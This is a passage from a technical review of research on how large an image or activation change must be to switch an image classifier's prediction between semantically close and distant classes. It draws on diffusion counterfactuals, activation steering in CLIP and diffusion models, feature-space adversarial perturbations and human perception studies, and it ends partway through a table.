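The model then removes the noise one level at a time. At each level it first estimates the clean image, because an ordinary classifier has not learned to read noisy ones. The classifier evaluates this estimate, and the method computes two gradients. One shows how to make the target class more probable, and the other shows how to increase the distance from the original. The method scales both to length 1 and combines them:

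push = 0.1 × target gradient − 0.15 × distance gradient

It scales this push to suit the current noise level, adds it to the model's prediction for the next, slightly cleaner image, and repeats until no noise is left.

When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion process with an ordinary classifier alone, the classifier labelled a ladybird "weevil" with a probability of 0.99, although the picture had hardly changed. They therefore added a second, adversarially trained classifier, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. They guide the process with the second classifier's gradient, rotating it where necessary to within 30° of the first classifier's gradient.

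Farid and colleagues found that this second, adversarially trained classifier strongly influences the result. In a test on 100 images, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60° apart about 98% of the time, so the method almost always had to turn the second classifier's gradient. The edits looked much like those made with the second classifier alone. The size of such an edit may therefore depend more on how classes are arranged in the second classifier than on the classifier under study.

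Their own method needs no second classifier. It works in the compressed latent space of a diffusion model trained with class labels or captions, and it discards any part of the classifier's gradient that points more than about 45° away from the diffusion model's direction for the target class. This filter lowered the success rate from 98% to 83% but made the images considerably more realistic. So even for close targets, the success rate depends heavily on how strictly a method enforces realism.

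#### Controls on the strength of the edit

The starting noise level and the distance weight are the main controls. Augustin and colleagues tried starting at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full noise and chose 50% as the best compromise between closeness, realism and visible features of the target. They varied the distance weight from 0.05 to 0.25 and chose 0.15 for similar reasons.

The four published examples that vary the starting noise level all have target classes semantically close to the original. A Siamese cat was changed to an "Egyptian cat" with a confidence of 0.99 when the edit started at 50% or 75% noise, and 0.76 when it started at 25%. When a jellyfish was changed to a sea anemone, the confidence was at least 0.97 at all three levels.

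Farid and colleagues observed that edits change coarse shapes in the early denoising steps and textures in the later ones, much as early and late layers do in a GAN. Changing an image to a class with a different outline may therefore require more starting noise than changing it to one that differs only in texture. An experimenter could test this by recording the lowest starting noise at which edits to each target class succeed.

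Fixed settings, though, limit how much the edit can grow to suit the target. Augustin and colleagues scale both gradients to length 1, so the combined push always has a length between 0.05 and 0.25 before the final scaling, whether the target is another breed of dog or a ship. The number of steps is also fixed. If a target needs a larger change, the edit may therefore fail to reach it, and the average edit would look no larger than for an easy target.

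### How the studies choose their targets

For their main measurements, Augustin and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes by WordNet position and took each target class from the same group as the source class. They wanted subtle changes between similar classes and excluded "meaningless" ones, such as turning a Granny Smith apple into a container ship. Farid and colleagues picked each ImageNet target at random from the four classes with the shortest WordNet path to the source class.

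This choice makes sense for explaining predictions, because turning an apple into a ship reveals little about how the classifier recognises apples. But it leaves the effect of semantic distance untested. For example, if edits towards the four nearest classes averaged 40 in length, edits towards the most distant classes could average 40 or 120, and the results for the nearest classes wouldn't show which.

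Classes that are close in WordNet can still look very different. One of Farid and colleagues' ImageNet examples turns an alp into a coral reef, which changes the whole picture. For photographs of pets and flowers, they instead chose targets by visual similarity, using a network trained without labels. One pet example turns a Birman cat into an American pit bull, a dog, even though the data include other cat breeds. Such pairs could help separate the effects of meaning and appearance if their edit sizes were known, but Farid and colleagues show these two only as pictures.

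#### What happens when the target is far away

Both studies report failures with distant targets. Augustin and colleagues say their method can fail when the original image is not similar to the target class. Their examples come from their user study, where the target and source classes belonged to the same WordNet category, so dissimilarity caused failures even within a category.

Farid and colleagues likewise report that a large distance to the target class makes the edit difficult. They suggest raising the classifier's weight and lowering the distance weight, but warn that the result may then be further from the original. They also suggest using more diffusion steps, which takes longer.

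These observations support the idea that distant targets need larger edits, but they come from selected pictures. Neither study compares image distance, realism or success rate between close and distant targets.

Comparing averages from different papers can't show whether more distant target classes require larger edits. Augustin and colleagues report an average Euclidean length of 48 for their edits, but Farid and colleagues measured 24 for the same method with a different classifier and different targets. Both studies used close targets, so a larger average from a separate study of distant targets would be hard to interpret. Edits made in a compressed latent space are also harder to compare, because the decoder fills in fine details that increase the pixel distance without helping to change the class.

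#### Numbers for individual pairs

Farid and colleagues give separate results for three pairs of closely related classes. They compared their method with ACE, which searches for an adversarial perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to make it more meaningful. The table gives the share of images whose prediction changed to the target class.

| Method | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian cat and Persian cat |
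|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, penalty on the sum of pixel changes | 47% | 77% | 85% |
| ACE, penalty on Euclidean length | 81% | 95% | 97% |
| Farid and colleagues, model trained on classes | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| Farid and colleagues, model trained on captions | 81% | 98% | 99% |

Zebras and sorrels were the hardest pair for all four methods, possibly because a zebra's stripes cover its whole body, so the edit has to add or remove a pattern over a large area. Close pairs can therefore differ considerably in difficulty, but three pairs are far too few to relate that difficulty to semantic distance.

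The same pair, zebras and sorrels, also had the smallest changes for every method. Farid and colleagues measured the changes by how similar each edited image was to its original in another network's activations. Across all methods and pairs, similarity and success rate had a rank correlation of −0.83, so edits that changed the image more also succeeded more often. If such averages include failed edits, a difficult target can appear to need a smaller change than an easy one. An experiment on semantic distance should therefore average only the successful edits and report the failures separately, or strengthen each edit until it succeeds.

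Augustin and colleagues print the classifier's confidence under many of their example images, such as 0.99 for a chimpanzee turned into an orangutan. They report edit lengths only as averages over all classes, not for individual pairs of classes.

#### Later methods

More recent work has focused on how to make the edit. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) first identifies the region that distinguishes the two classes, then edits it without using an adversarially trained classifier. *FiRe* (2026) points out that a fixed region may not suit an edit if the important features change along the way. Such limits could matter more for distant targets, because turning an apple into a container ship would mean editing beyond the apple's outline, while the stripes needed to turn a horse into a zebra fit within the horse's.

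*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives an example with only two classes, "blond" and "non-blond", so there is no closer or more distant target to choose. The classifier changed its answer when an edit darkened the hair, but also when an edit added a beard. The beard edit relies on a chance association in the training data, and such shortcuts could make the required edit smaller than the meanings of the classes suggest.

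*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to move an image directly towards a class that the user names. The model works on raw pixels, which avoids the extra pixel changes a decoder introduces, and needs much less computation than earlier diffusion methods. Both features would make it easier to edit the same photographs towards many target classes at different semantic distances.

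### A close pair and a distant pair

Farid and colleagues edited photographs to switch between two similar classes, "sorrel" (a horse) and "zebra", while *MidSteer* describes switching "horse" to a more distant concept, "motorcycle", inside a diffusion model.

An edit that turns a sorrel into a zebra must replace the plain brown coat with black and white stripes and perhaps make the mane shorter and stiffer. The outline, pose and grass can stay almost the same.

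To turn a horse into a motorcycle, an edit must replace the head and body with handlebars, a seat and an engine, the legs with two wheels, and the hair with metal and rubber. A rider and the field could stay, though motorcycles are more common on roads. A plausible edit therefore changes the horse's outline, parts and materials, whereas turning the horse into a zebra mainly changes its surface.

By this count, switching between the distant classes requires a much larger change to the picture. That conclusion comes from comparing how the two animals and the machine look, and no published measurement puts both edits on the same scale. As the alp and the coral reef show, an edit between classes that are close in WordNet can also involve many visible changes.

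### Adding directions to a diffusion model's activations

An experimenter can also change the diffusion model's own activations instead of guiding each step with a classifier. Many diffusion models remove noise with a U-Net, a network that compresses the image through smaller and smaller layers and then expands it. Researchers call the activations at the narrowest point *h*-space. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), these activations, taken over all denoising steps, determine most of the image's high-level content, but not every detail.

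*Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) adds the same unit-length direction, multiplied by a strength α, to these activations at every denoising step. Combined into one vector, the changes from all *N* steps have a total length of |α|√*N*, which is 7.1|α| for 50 steps and 10|α| for 100. Experiments that compare two target classes should therefore use the same number of steps for both or report the total length.

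*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an earlier method that looks for changes to the noisy image that strongly affect *h*-space. That method strengthens an edit by applying it repeatedly, using a procedure meant to keep the image realistic.

The same activation change can also produce stronger or weaker edits, depending on how the model uses it. At each step, the model combines an estimate of the clean image with a term that points back towards the noisy one. A technique called Asyrp uses the changed activations only to compute the clean-image estimate. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* reports that this amplifies the edit, although edits also work without it. The length of the activation change alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much the picture will change.

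The edits in these studies are only indirectly relevant to class switching. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* demonstrates adding a smile, and *FLUID* (2025) replaces a face's identity to protect the person's privacy. Both edits turn one face into another. They show that the bottleneck is an effective place to change content, but they don't allow a comparison between close and distant target classes.

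### Switching one concept for another

*MidSteer* comes closer to a comparison because it gives results for individual pairs of concepts. The experiments used two text-to-image diffusion models, SDXL and SANA, and changed the activations in every cross-attention layer, where the text prompt influences the picture. For example, the researchers used 80 prompts asking for a horse, each with ten random starting points, and tried to make the model draw a motorcycle instead. They did not use *h*-space or compare one cross-attention layer with another, so the results don't show which layer is easiest to edit.

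CLIP scored how well each picture matched the names of the source and target concepts. In the horse-to-motorcycle edit on SDXL, the score for "motorcycle" rose from 49.1 to 68.7, close to the 70.7 for SDXL's ordinary motorcycle images. The score for "horse" fell from 71.0 to 51.2. CLIP scores measure how far the content has moved, but not exactly when a classifier's prediction would switch.

LEACE-Switch, one of several editing methods the paper tests, is meant to erase the source concept at strength 1 and replace it with the target at strength 2. The table shows how far the target's score moved from its level for ordinary source pictures towards its level for ordinary target pictures, as a percentage we calculated from the published scores.

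| Switch | SDXL, strength 1 | SDXL, strength 2 | SANA, strength 1 | SANA, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy to Mickey | 64% | 94% | 28% | 73% |
| Horse to motorcycle | 34% | 91% | 28% | 101% |
| Chihuahua to muffin | 8% | 64% | 29% | 57% |

Snoopy and Mickey are both cartoon animals, so they are closer in meaning than the other two pairs. On SDXL, strength 1 moved this pair much further towards the target than the others, as expected if semantically closer classes need weaker edits. But on SANA, all three pairs moved equally far at strength 1, and the horses changed more completely than Snoopy did at strength 2. The three pairs therefore show no consistent effect of semantic distance.

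Chihuahuas and muffins gave the weakest results at strength 2 on both models, although the two are known for looking alike in photographs. Increasing the strength doesn't always help. With the paper's main method, also called MidSteer, the muffin score on SANA fell from 60.5 at strength 1 to 51.8 at strength 5, below the 55.0 for unaltered chihuahuas. An experimenter looking for the smallest sufficient change would have to try a range of strengths for every pair.

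#### Why equal strengths hide the distance

As in steering with a difference of means, equal strengths do not mean equal changes here. MidSteer's formula represents each concept by a direction in the activations, after rescaling them so that all directions vary equally. If the two concept directions have equal lengths and a cosine of *c*, the length of the change is

length = β × *p* × √(2(1 − *c*))

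Here β is the strength and *p* is how strongly the activation contains the source concept. With β = 1 and the same *p*, the activation changes by 0.63*p* for a close pair with *c* = 0.8 and by 1.41*p*, more than twice as much, for an unrelated pair with *c* = 0. A horse can therefore turn into a motorcycle at the same strength as Snoopy turns into Mickey, even if the activations have to move much further. *MidSteer* reports the strengths but not the lengths of the changes, which are needed to test the relation.

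#### Related and unrelated bystanders

The researchers also checked how the switch from horse to motorcycle affected other prompts. On SDXL, prompts for cows still produced cows at strength 2, with a score of 65.9 for "cow" and 50.9 for "motorcycle". At strength 2.5 the scores were 55.1 and 62.6, so the cows had largely become motorcycles too. Prompts for pigs and dogs still produced those animals even at strength 5.

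The formula suggests a reason, since the size of the change depends on *p*, and a cow's activations probably contain more of the "horse" direction than a pig's or a dog's do. Similarity to the source concept thus affects how large a change the method applies to a picture, which is different from how large a change the picture needs. The effect also depends on the model, since on SANA the cows were still recognisable as cows at strength 5.

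## Changing the classifier's own activations

Changing the activations inside a classifier can also change its prediction. In some experiments, researchers keep the image fixed and add a direction to a hidden layer's activations. In others, they use a search to alter the pixels slightly, solely to make one hidden layer respond as it would to a different image. The published results cover differences between layers much better than differences between pairs of classes.

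### How classes separate through the layers

Steering towards a class mean is likely to work best at a layer where images lie close to the mean of their own class. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measured this at several depths of ResNet classifiers. At each depth, they computed the class means from the training images, found the mean nearest to each test image, and counted how often that mean's class differed from the full network's prediction. The table converts their figures to the share of test images for which the two agreed at the end of training. The four blocks are successive groups of layers, and the pooled layer is the penultimate one.

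| Images | Classes | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Pooled layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47% | 59% | 74% | 90% | 99.6% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 40% | 43% | 49% | 85% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 23% | 30% | 41% | 62% | 95% |

On every dataset, the nearest class mean matches the final prediction more often in deeper layers. In block 1 on CIFAR-10, it matches for fewer than half of the images, which is better than the 10% expected by chance but still makes the class means there a poor guide to the final prediction. Shifting a dog image's activations in the direction from the dog mean to the truck mean may therefore leave them in a region that the later layers don't map to "truck".

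On CIFAR-100, agreement rises from 62% to 95% between block 4 and the pooled layer, which averages the activations over all positions in the image. Before the averaging, a dog on the left of a picture and a dog on the right produce different activations, even if the network detects both. A single direction for "dog" therefore fits block 4 less well than the pooled layer.

The depth at which classes separate also depends on training. When Ben-Shaul and Dekel added a penalty that pulled activations towards their class means in earlier layers, agreement improved at almost every depth. Their figures average over all classes, so they don't show whether dogs separate from trucks earlier than from cats. The figures also don't measure the effect of perturbations. A search that finds a separate direction for each image could still easily change the prediction at a layer where the class means separate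 the classes poorly.

### Making one image's activations match another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, ran such a search. They took a source image and a target image of another class, chose a layer, and altered the source image to make this distance as small as possible:

distance = ‖activations of the altered image − activations of the target image‖

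No pixel value could change by more than a fixed cap, usually 10/255 of the brightness range. The search ignored class labels, so any change in the prediction happened only because the hidden layer's activations had come to resemble those of the target image.

One test used 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, each with a source image and a target image. The source image was altered so that its activations at the penultimate layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, would match the target's. None of the altered images kept its source class, and 95 took the target's class. On several other networks, 97% to 100% took the target's class. People saw almost no difference between the altered images and the originals.

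The match was closer at higher layers than at lower ones, and Sabour and colleagues raised the cap on pixel changes for layers near the input. A small pixel change can thus move a late layer's activations almost all the way to another image's, but it moves an early layer's activations less of the way. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that a perturbation starts small and grows through the network. It doesn't show that late layers are the easiest to change directly, because the experiment limited the change in the pixels but not the change in the hidden layer.

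Random pairs of ImageNet classes are mostly unrelated, so the 95% success rate shows that a large semantic distance rarely prevents a switch. But because nearly every attempt succeeded, the test can't show whether a related target class would have needed a smaller change.

#### Which layer to aim at

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues compared layers systematically in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their search also pulled the source image's activations towards those of a target image, taking ten steps and changing each pixel by at most 7% of the brightness range. They then gave the altered image to a second network, ResNet-50, and counted how often it predicted the target class. The table compares the best layer they found with the best of three attacks that work on the class scores. Layers are numbered from the input, within a sample spread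 evenly through each network.

| Images | Network used for the search | Best layer | Reached target, best layer | Reached target, best standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 21 | 75% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 6 | 56% | 38% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 7 | 2.6% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the best depth was late in DenseNet and in the middle of VGG19, but on ImageNet it was early to middle in DenseNet. The pattern across layers stayed the same when Inkawhich and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 as the second network, so the pattern seems to depend on the network used for the search.

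They also measured the angles between activations of images from the same class and from different classes. On CIFAR-10, the best layers separated the classes well, although the layer that separated them most was not always the best. On ImageNet, no layer of DenseNet separated the classes well, which may be why so few images reached their targets.

The low ImageNet figure is only partly due to the attack's failure to transfer from DenseNet to ResNet-50. Of the images that reached the target class on DenseNet, 8.6% also reached it on ResNet-50. Since only 2.6% of all images reached it on ResNet-50, at most 30% can have reached it on DenseNet. Matching one target image at a fairly early layer therefore often failed even on DenseNet, the network under attack. Sabour and colleagues did far better at a penultimate layer with a smaller perturbation cap, though their search could run for many more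 steps.

Inkawhich and colleagues chose the target classes at random and reported no results for individual pairs of classes. For each source image, they picked the target image whose activations were furthest from the source's, out of 20 candidates on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-10. An experiment on semantic distance would need to select target images differently, because picking the furthest one makes every target harder to reach. The added difficulty is greatest for classes whose images vary widely, regardless of how close they are in meaning to the source class.

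### How a pixel change grows from layer to layer

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a separate generator for each layer of a digit classifier to see what happens between the pixels and the prediction. Each generator turns that layer's activations into a picture of a digit that keeps the features the classifier relies on. The researchers used PGD to perturb the pixels of MNIST digits, accepting any wrong label as a success. In the generated pictures, an altered 0 looked more like a 6 with each successive layer.

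They then gave the generated pictures back to the classifier and counted how many it assigned to the original digit.

| Classifier | First convolutional layer | Second | Third | Fourth | First fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 26% | 22% | 10% | 4% |
| Adversarially trained | 95% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 90% |

In the ordinary classifier, most of the damage happens in the first two layers, and later layers add to it. In the adversarially trained classifier, the same kind of perturbation has little effect from the start. The generators are imperfect, so small differences between layers mean little, but the difference between the two classifiers is large.

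The wrong labels also depended on the original digit. About 39% of the altered 0s became 6s, and a similar share of the 7s became 3s, compared with 11% if the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. In the generated pictures, the 6 kept most of the strokes of the 0, and the 3 was a curved version of the 7. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can move existing strokes more easily than it can create new ones. That would make similarity of shape matter inside the network, although the new label alone doesn't show how much further away the other digits were.

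### Sparse autoencoders and steering in CLIP

Recent work often steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *n* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present in the image. Training rewards an accurate sum in which most of the *f* values are zero or close to it. The directions are called features. Many of them match one recognisable thing, such as blond hair, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To steer the classifier, the experimenter sets one *f* to a new value and runs the later layers.

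Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, changed activations in CLIP's image encoder. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding, so the text embeddings have the same role as the weight vectors in an ordinary classifier. The image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them together through 12 layers, numbered here from 0 to 11.

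The researchers gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words in place of class names. For each feature, they set *f* to a high value on all patches, recorded how the probability of every word changed, and computed

steerability = average over images of the sum of (change in probability)² over all words

A feature's steerability is about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. The threshold for calling a feature steerable was 0.1.

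At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed, compared with 10% to 15% across the deeper layers. About 100 of the 1,322 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The sampled features led to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while the same fraction of the layer's neurons led to about 50. So even at the last layer, most words had no sampled feature that led to them.

These figures describe a feature's effect at full strength. Joseph and colleagues set *f* to 150 because larger values changed nothing further, much as an attack with a very large budget reaches every target. The useful measurement for semantic distance is the lowest *f* that switches the prediction, starting from images of close and distant source classes. The researchers plot steerability against strength for a few features, but they average over images without separating them by class.

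Close targets can be difficult to reach because a push towards one class can also raise the logits of related classes, and one of those may end up highest. Strengthening the "dragon" feature moved the probability to "dragon" alone, but strengthening the "apache" feature, named after the helicopter, spread it over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

#### The best layer for removing a feature

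Joseph and colleagues also set features to zero to stop CLIP from relying on misleading clues. For photographs of celebrities, they removed features for blond hair, which had affected CLIP's classification of faces as male or female. For composite pictures of birds, they removed features for land and water, because CLIP tended to classify a bird as a waterbird or landbird by its background. They measured accuracy on the group of images with the most errors.

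For the faces, layers 7 and 8 worked best, raising this accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. For the birds, layer 2 worked best, raising it from 22.4% to 24.6%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in earlier layers, before they mix with other features, while local features such as hair are easier to isolate in later layers.

The evidence for the faces is weak. All the percentages for that group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 images, and the improvement is only six images. Layer 11 classified just one fewer image correctly than layers 7 and 8. The results for the birds were clearer in a second version of the test, which allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Accuracy on the worst group reached 36.6% at layer 5 but only 23.8% at layer 11. By the last layer, the background had apparently become hard to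 separate from the bird. If a switch between two classes depends mainly on the background, a middle layer may therefore be a better place to make it than a late one.

### Steering without a target class

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to make CLIP more accurate, without telling it which class to favour. For each image, they strengthened all the features already active in the class token, the part of the activations from which CLIP computes its image embedding. Apart from the autoencoder's own error, this amounts to

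new activation = old activation + α(old activation − average activation)

They then scaled the result back to its original length. The push moves each image away from the average of all images, which exaggerates what is distinctive about it. Their best settings for CIFAR-100 on one version of CLIP use an α of 1.05, which roughly doubles the image's deviation from the average before the rescaling.

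On another version of CLIP, they compared different numbers of steered layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 without steering was 63.96%.

| Steered layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

Layer 12 is the last layer in this numbering. The comparison measures improvement in accuracy, not how easily a prediction switches class. If a small push at one layer changes many predictions, that sensitivity could itself lower accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues also pushed more layers at once without testing layer 10 or 11 alone, so the decline may come from the combined size of two or three pushes. They suggest that the changes compound as they pass forward.

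#### Which predictions changed

Some of the corrected errors give indirect evidence about pairs of classes. Tractors, which CLIP had most often mistaken for lawn mowers, gained the most, with accuracy rising from 55% to 80%. Accuracy also rose from 35% to 58% for forests, which CLIP had confused with pine trees; from 53% to 74% for men, confused with boys; and from 61% to 76% for snakes, confused with worms. A moderate change to the last layer's activations was enough to switch many predictions between similar classes.

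Nearby boundaries would produce this result. But CLIP mostly confuses similar classes, so the method had few chances to correct errors between dissimilar ones, such as a tractor labelled "dolphin". The content of the images also helped the pushes, since each image showed the class it was moved to.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also built a direction for each CIFAR-100 class by averaging the sparse features of the ten images that CLIP assigned to that class most confidently. Steering every image towards its correct class raised CLIP's accuracy from 61.1% to 97.5%, so at least 94% of the misclassified images must have switched to the correct class. Steering towards a named class can therefore be very reliable, at least when the image belongs to that class.

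The directions for different classes had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, but some pairs nearly coincided:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| beetle and cockroach | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| mouse and shrew | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| dolphin and shark | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| bowl and cup | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| average pair | 0.23 | 1.24 |

The last column is calculated as √(2(1 − cosine)), which assumes that all directions have length 1. By this measure, moving an activation from "beetle" to "cockroach" takes about a third of the change that an average pair needs. These are the most direct figures on class pairs from inside an image encoder, and they support an effect of semantic distance. However, they show only where the classes lie. The point at which the prediction switches also depends on the weight vectors, as the boundary formula shows for an ordinary classifier, or on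 the text embeddings in CLIP.

The ten most similar pairs also reflect a mix of meaning and appearance. Dolphins and sharks have similar bodies and live in the sea, but dolphins are mammals and sharks are fish. A taxonomy would put the dolphin closer to the otter, but that pair isn't among the ten.

### What single units do to the picture

Changing an activation doesn't produce an image, so it can be hard to tell what the change means. In *Linking in Style* (2024), Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube fitted a linear map from the activations in ResNet-50's penultimate layer to the latent space of the image generator StyleGAN-XL. To fit the map, they generated 5,000 images for each of several classes and recorded the classifier's activations for each image. They could then change an activation and generate the corresponding image.

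They varied each of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer separately, from its lowest to its highest observed value. Some units mostly changed one part of a dog, such as the length of its legs or ears, while others changed several parts together. The researchers measured the effect on the prediction by giving the new images to the classifier, using 100 images for each of five dog breeds. A unit counted as relevant to a breed if varying it changed that breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average.

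Most of the relevant units were relevant to only one breed, but a few were relevant to several. The most widely shared unit strongly affected predictions for Chihuahuas, Weimaraners, pugs and schnauzers, and in some images it alone changed the predicted class. No single unit was relevant to border collies. Even among dog breeds, then, source classes differ considerably in how easily a small part of the layer can switch the prediction.

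The effect of one unit on the logits can be calculated without a generator. If the unit's activation changes by *d*, the target's logit rises by *d* × (*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>) relative to the source's, where *w*<sub>t</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> are the two classes' weights for that unit. Wehrheim and colleagues' probabilities also depend on the linear map, the generator and all the layers of the classifier, because the change passes through them. A unit may look irrelevant because the generator can't produce the feature that the unit represents.

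They also changed many units at once to turn one dog breed into another. The search raised the target breed's logit, lowered the source breed's logit, and kept the generator's latent code close to the original. The ears grew steadily as a pug became a Chihuahua. The head, eyes and body became brighter around the decision boundary as a border collie became a Chihuahua. In both cases, the images just before and just after the switch looked the same, although the classifier's probabilities changed abruptly.

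These two switches would suit a test of similarity based on the model's responses. Changing single units had similar effects for pugs and Chihuahuas but different effects for border collies, so the two source classes lie at different distances from the same target. Wehrheim and colleagues used the switches to study which visible features changed, and their measurements describe the images. They chose similar classes to bring out fine details, so the comparison doesn't include switches such as dog to lobster.

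### Circuits for confusable classes

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, choose where to steer by looking for a circuit, a small set of connections between parts of a vision transformer that is enough to preserve its recognition of one class. They take an image with the object and a copy in which another model has painted over the object. They then replace the activations carried by one connection after another with those from the altered copy, and drop each connection whose replacement barely changes the class's logit.

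For steering, they compute a direction for each part of a circuit from the average difference between two sets of images, for example with and without a misleading word written on the picture. They then remove some of the activation along that direction:

new activation = old activation − α × (amount along the direction) × direction

The formula applies only when the amount is positive. Żukowska and colleagues report that deactivating circuits in this way can correct errors between easily confused classes. These classes are semantically close, so the corrections alone can't show how the required strength grows with semantic distance. As in *MidSteer*, the strength α alone would not show the size of the change.

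### Early or late?

The effect of a perturbation on the logits is easier to predict at a late layer, and at the penultimate layer the experimenter can calculate the change in every logit exactly. A perturbation at an early layer passes through all the layers in between, which may amplify it, suppress it or redirect it towards another class. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers receive the early perturbation plus any changes it caused in the layers between.

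The approximation for small pixel changes, the gap divided by the length of its gradient, also works for small changes to any layer's activations. For a given image, the gap between the two logits is the same whichever layer the experimenter picks. Only the gradient differs, and it includes the effect of all later layers. In an invented example, the gap is 4 for wolf and 10 for lobster.

| Layer | Gradient, wolf | Gradient, lobster | Distance to wolf | Distance to lobster | Typical distance between images |
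|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Late | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

In absolute terms, both targets need a smaller change at the early layer. As a share of the typical distance between images, both need a smaller change at the late layer, where the figure is 20% for each, compared with 25% for the wolf and 50% for the lobster at the early layer. The lobster therefore needs twice as large a change as the wolf at the early layer, but the same change at the late one. Which layer needs the smaller change can depend on how the change is measured, and the effect of semantic distance can depend on the layer.

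The result also depends on how the experimenter chooses the direction. A fixed direction between two class means should work better in late layers, because class means in early layers are only weakly related to the final prediction. A search that fits the direction to each image doesn't need the classes to be well separated, so it can easily change the prediction even from an early layer. DeepFool, for example, changed labels with tiny perturbations to the pixels, which separate the classes less well than any layer does.

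## Whether people also see the new class

When people still see the source class in a perturbed image, the size of the perturbation reflects how the classifier behaves. When people also see the target class, the size mostly reflects how much pictures of the two classes differ. Combining these cases can distort a comparison of close and distant targets. Suppose a perturbation of length 10 turns a husky into something people call a wolf, while another of length 10 makes the classifier predict "lobster" although people still see the husky. Semantic distance would seem to have no effect because the lengths are equal, but making people see a lobster might have taken a length of 40. Researchers can separate the two cases only by showing the images to people, as Dunn and colleagues did with their GAN images.

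### Small pixel changes that people notice

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether small pixel changes can also change what people see. Searching for such changes requires gradients, which no one can compute for a human brain, so they used classifiers to design the changes and then showed the altered images to people.

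They used four versions of ResNet50: an ordinary one and three adversarially trained on perturbations of length up to 1, 3 and 10. The categories were dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, each made up of several ImageNet classes. For each starting photograph, they used PGD to design one perturbation to drive the classifier away from the correct category and eight more to drive it towards the other categories, one for each. They repeated this with different limits on the perturbations' Euclidean length, concentrating on lengths up to 30.

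Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 30 changes a typical value by about 0.08. Two ImageNet photographs are usually about 130 apart. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random changes of length 30 or less hardly affected people, who made errors on 13.4% of the changed images and 11.6% of the originals.

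The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine categories. With perturbations of length 30 designed on the classifier trained at length 3, they chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a specific category, they chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Targeted perturbations designed on the ordinary classifier had no such effect.

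Blending the photograph with one from the target category, within the same limit, didn't work either. A change of length 30 covers less than a quarter of the usual distance between two photographs, so the blend still mostly shows the original. Untargeted changes of length 20 worked about as well when people saw the images for 0.8 seconds, so the brief viewing time doesn't explain the results.

These results show that the size of a perturbation designed on an ordinary classifier is a poor guide to what people see. Size is a better guide when the perturbation is designed on an adversarially trained classifier, but people still needed about twice as large a change as a second adversarially trained classifier did to abandon the original category equally often.

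The difference between 90% and 60% also suggests that it is easier to stop people from seeing the original category than to make them see a chosen one. Many of the failures could be due to distant targets, but some categories may be hard to reach whatever the original category, as "ship" was in the scratch experiment.

#### From any image to any category?

Gaziv and colleagues chart which categories people chose, but they don't compare close pairs with distant ones, so it's unclear whether turning a dog into a cat was easier than turning it into a crab. Other researchers could calculate the success rate for every pair from the perturbed images and anonymised responses, which Gaziv and colleagues have released. The range of distances would still be limited, because all nine categories are animals.

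They varied the starting images. The table gives the share of responses that matched the target at length 30, corrected for occasional random answers.

| Starting images | Target chosen |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original dataset | 60% |
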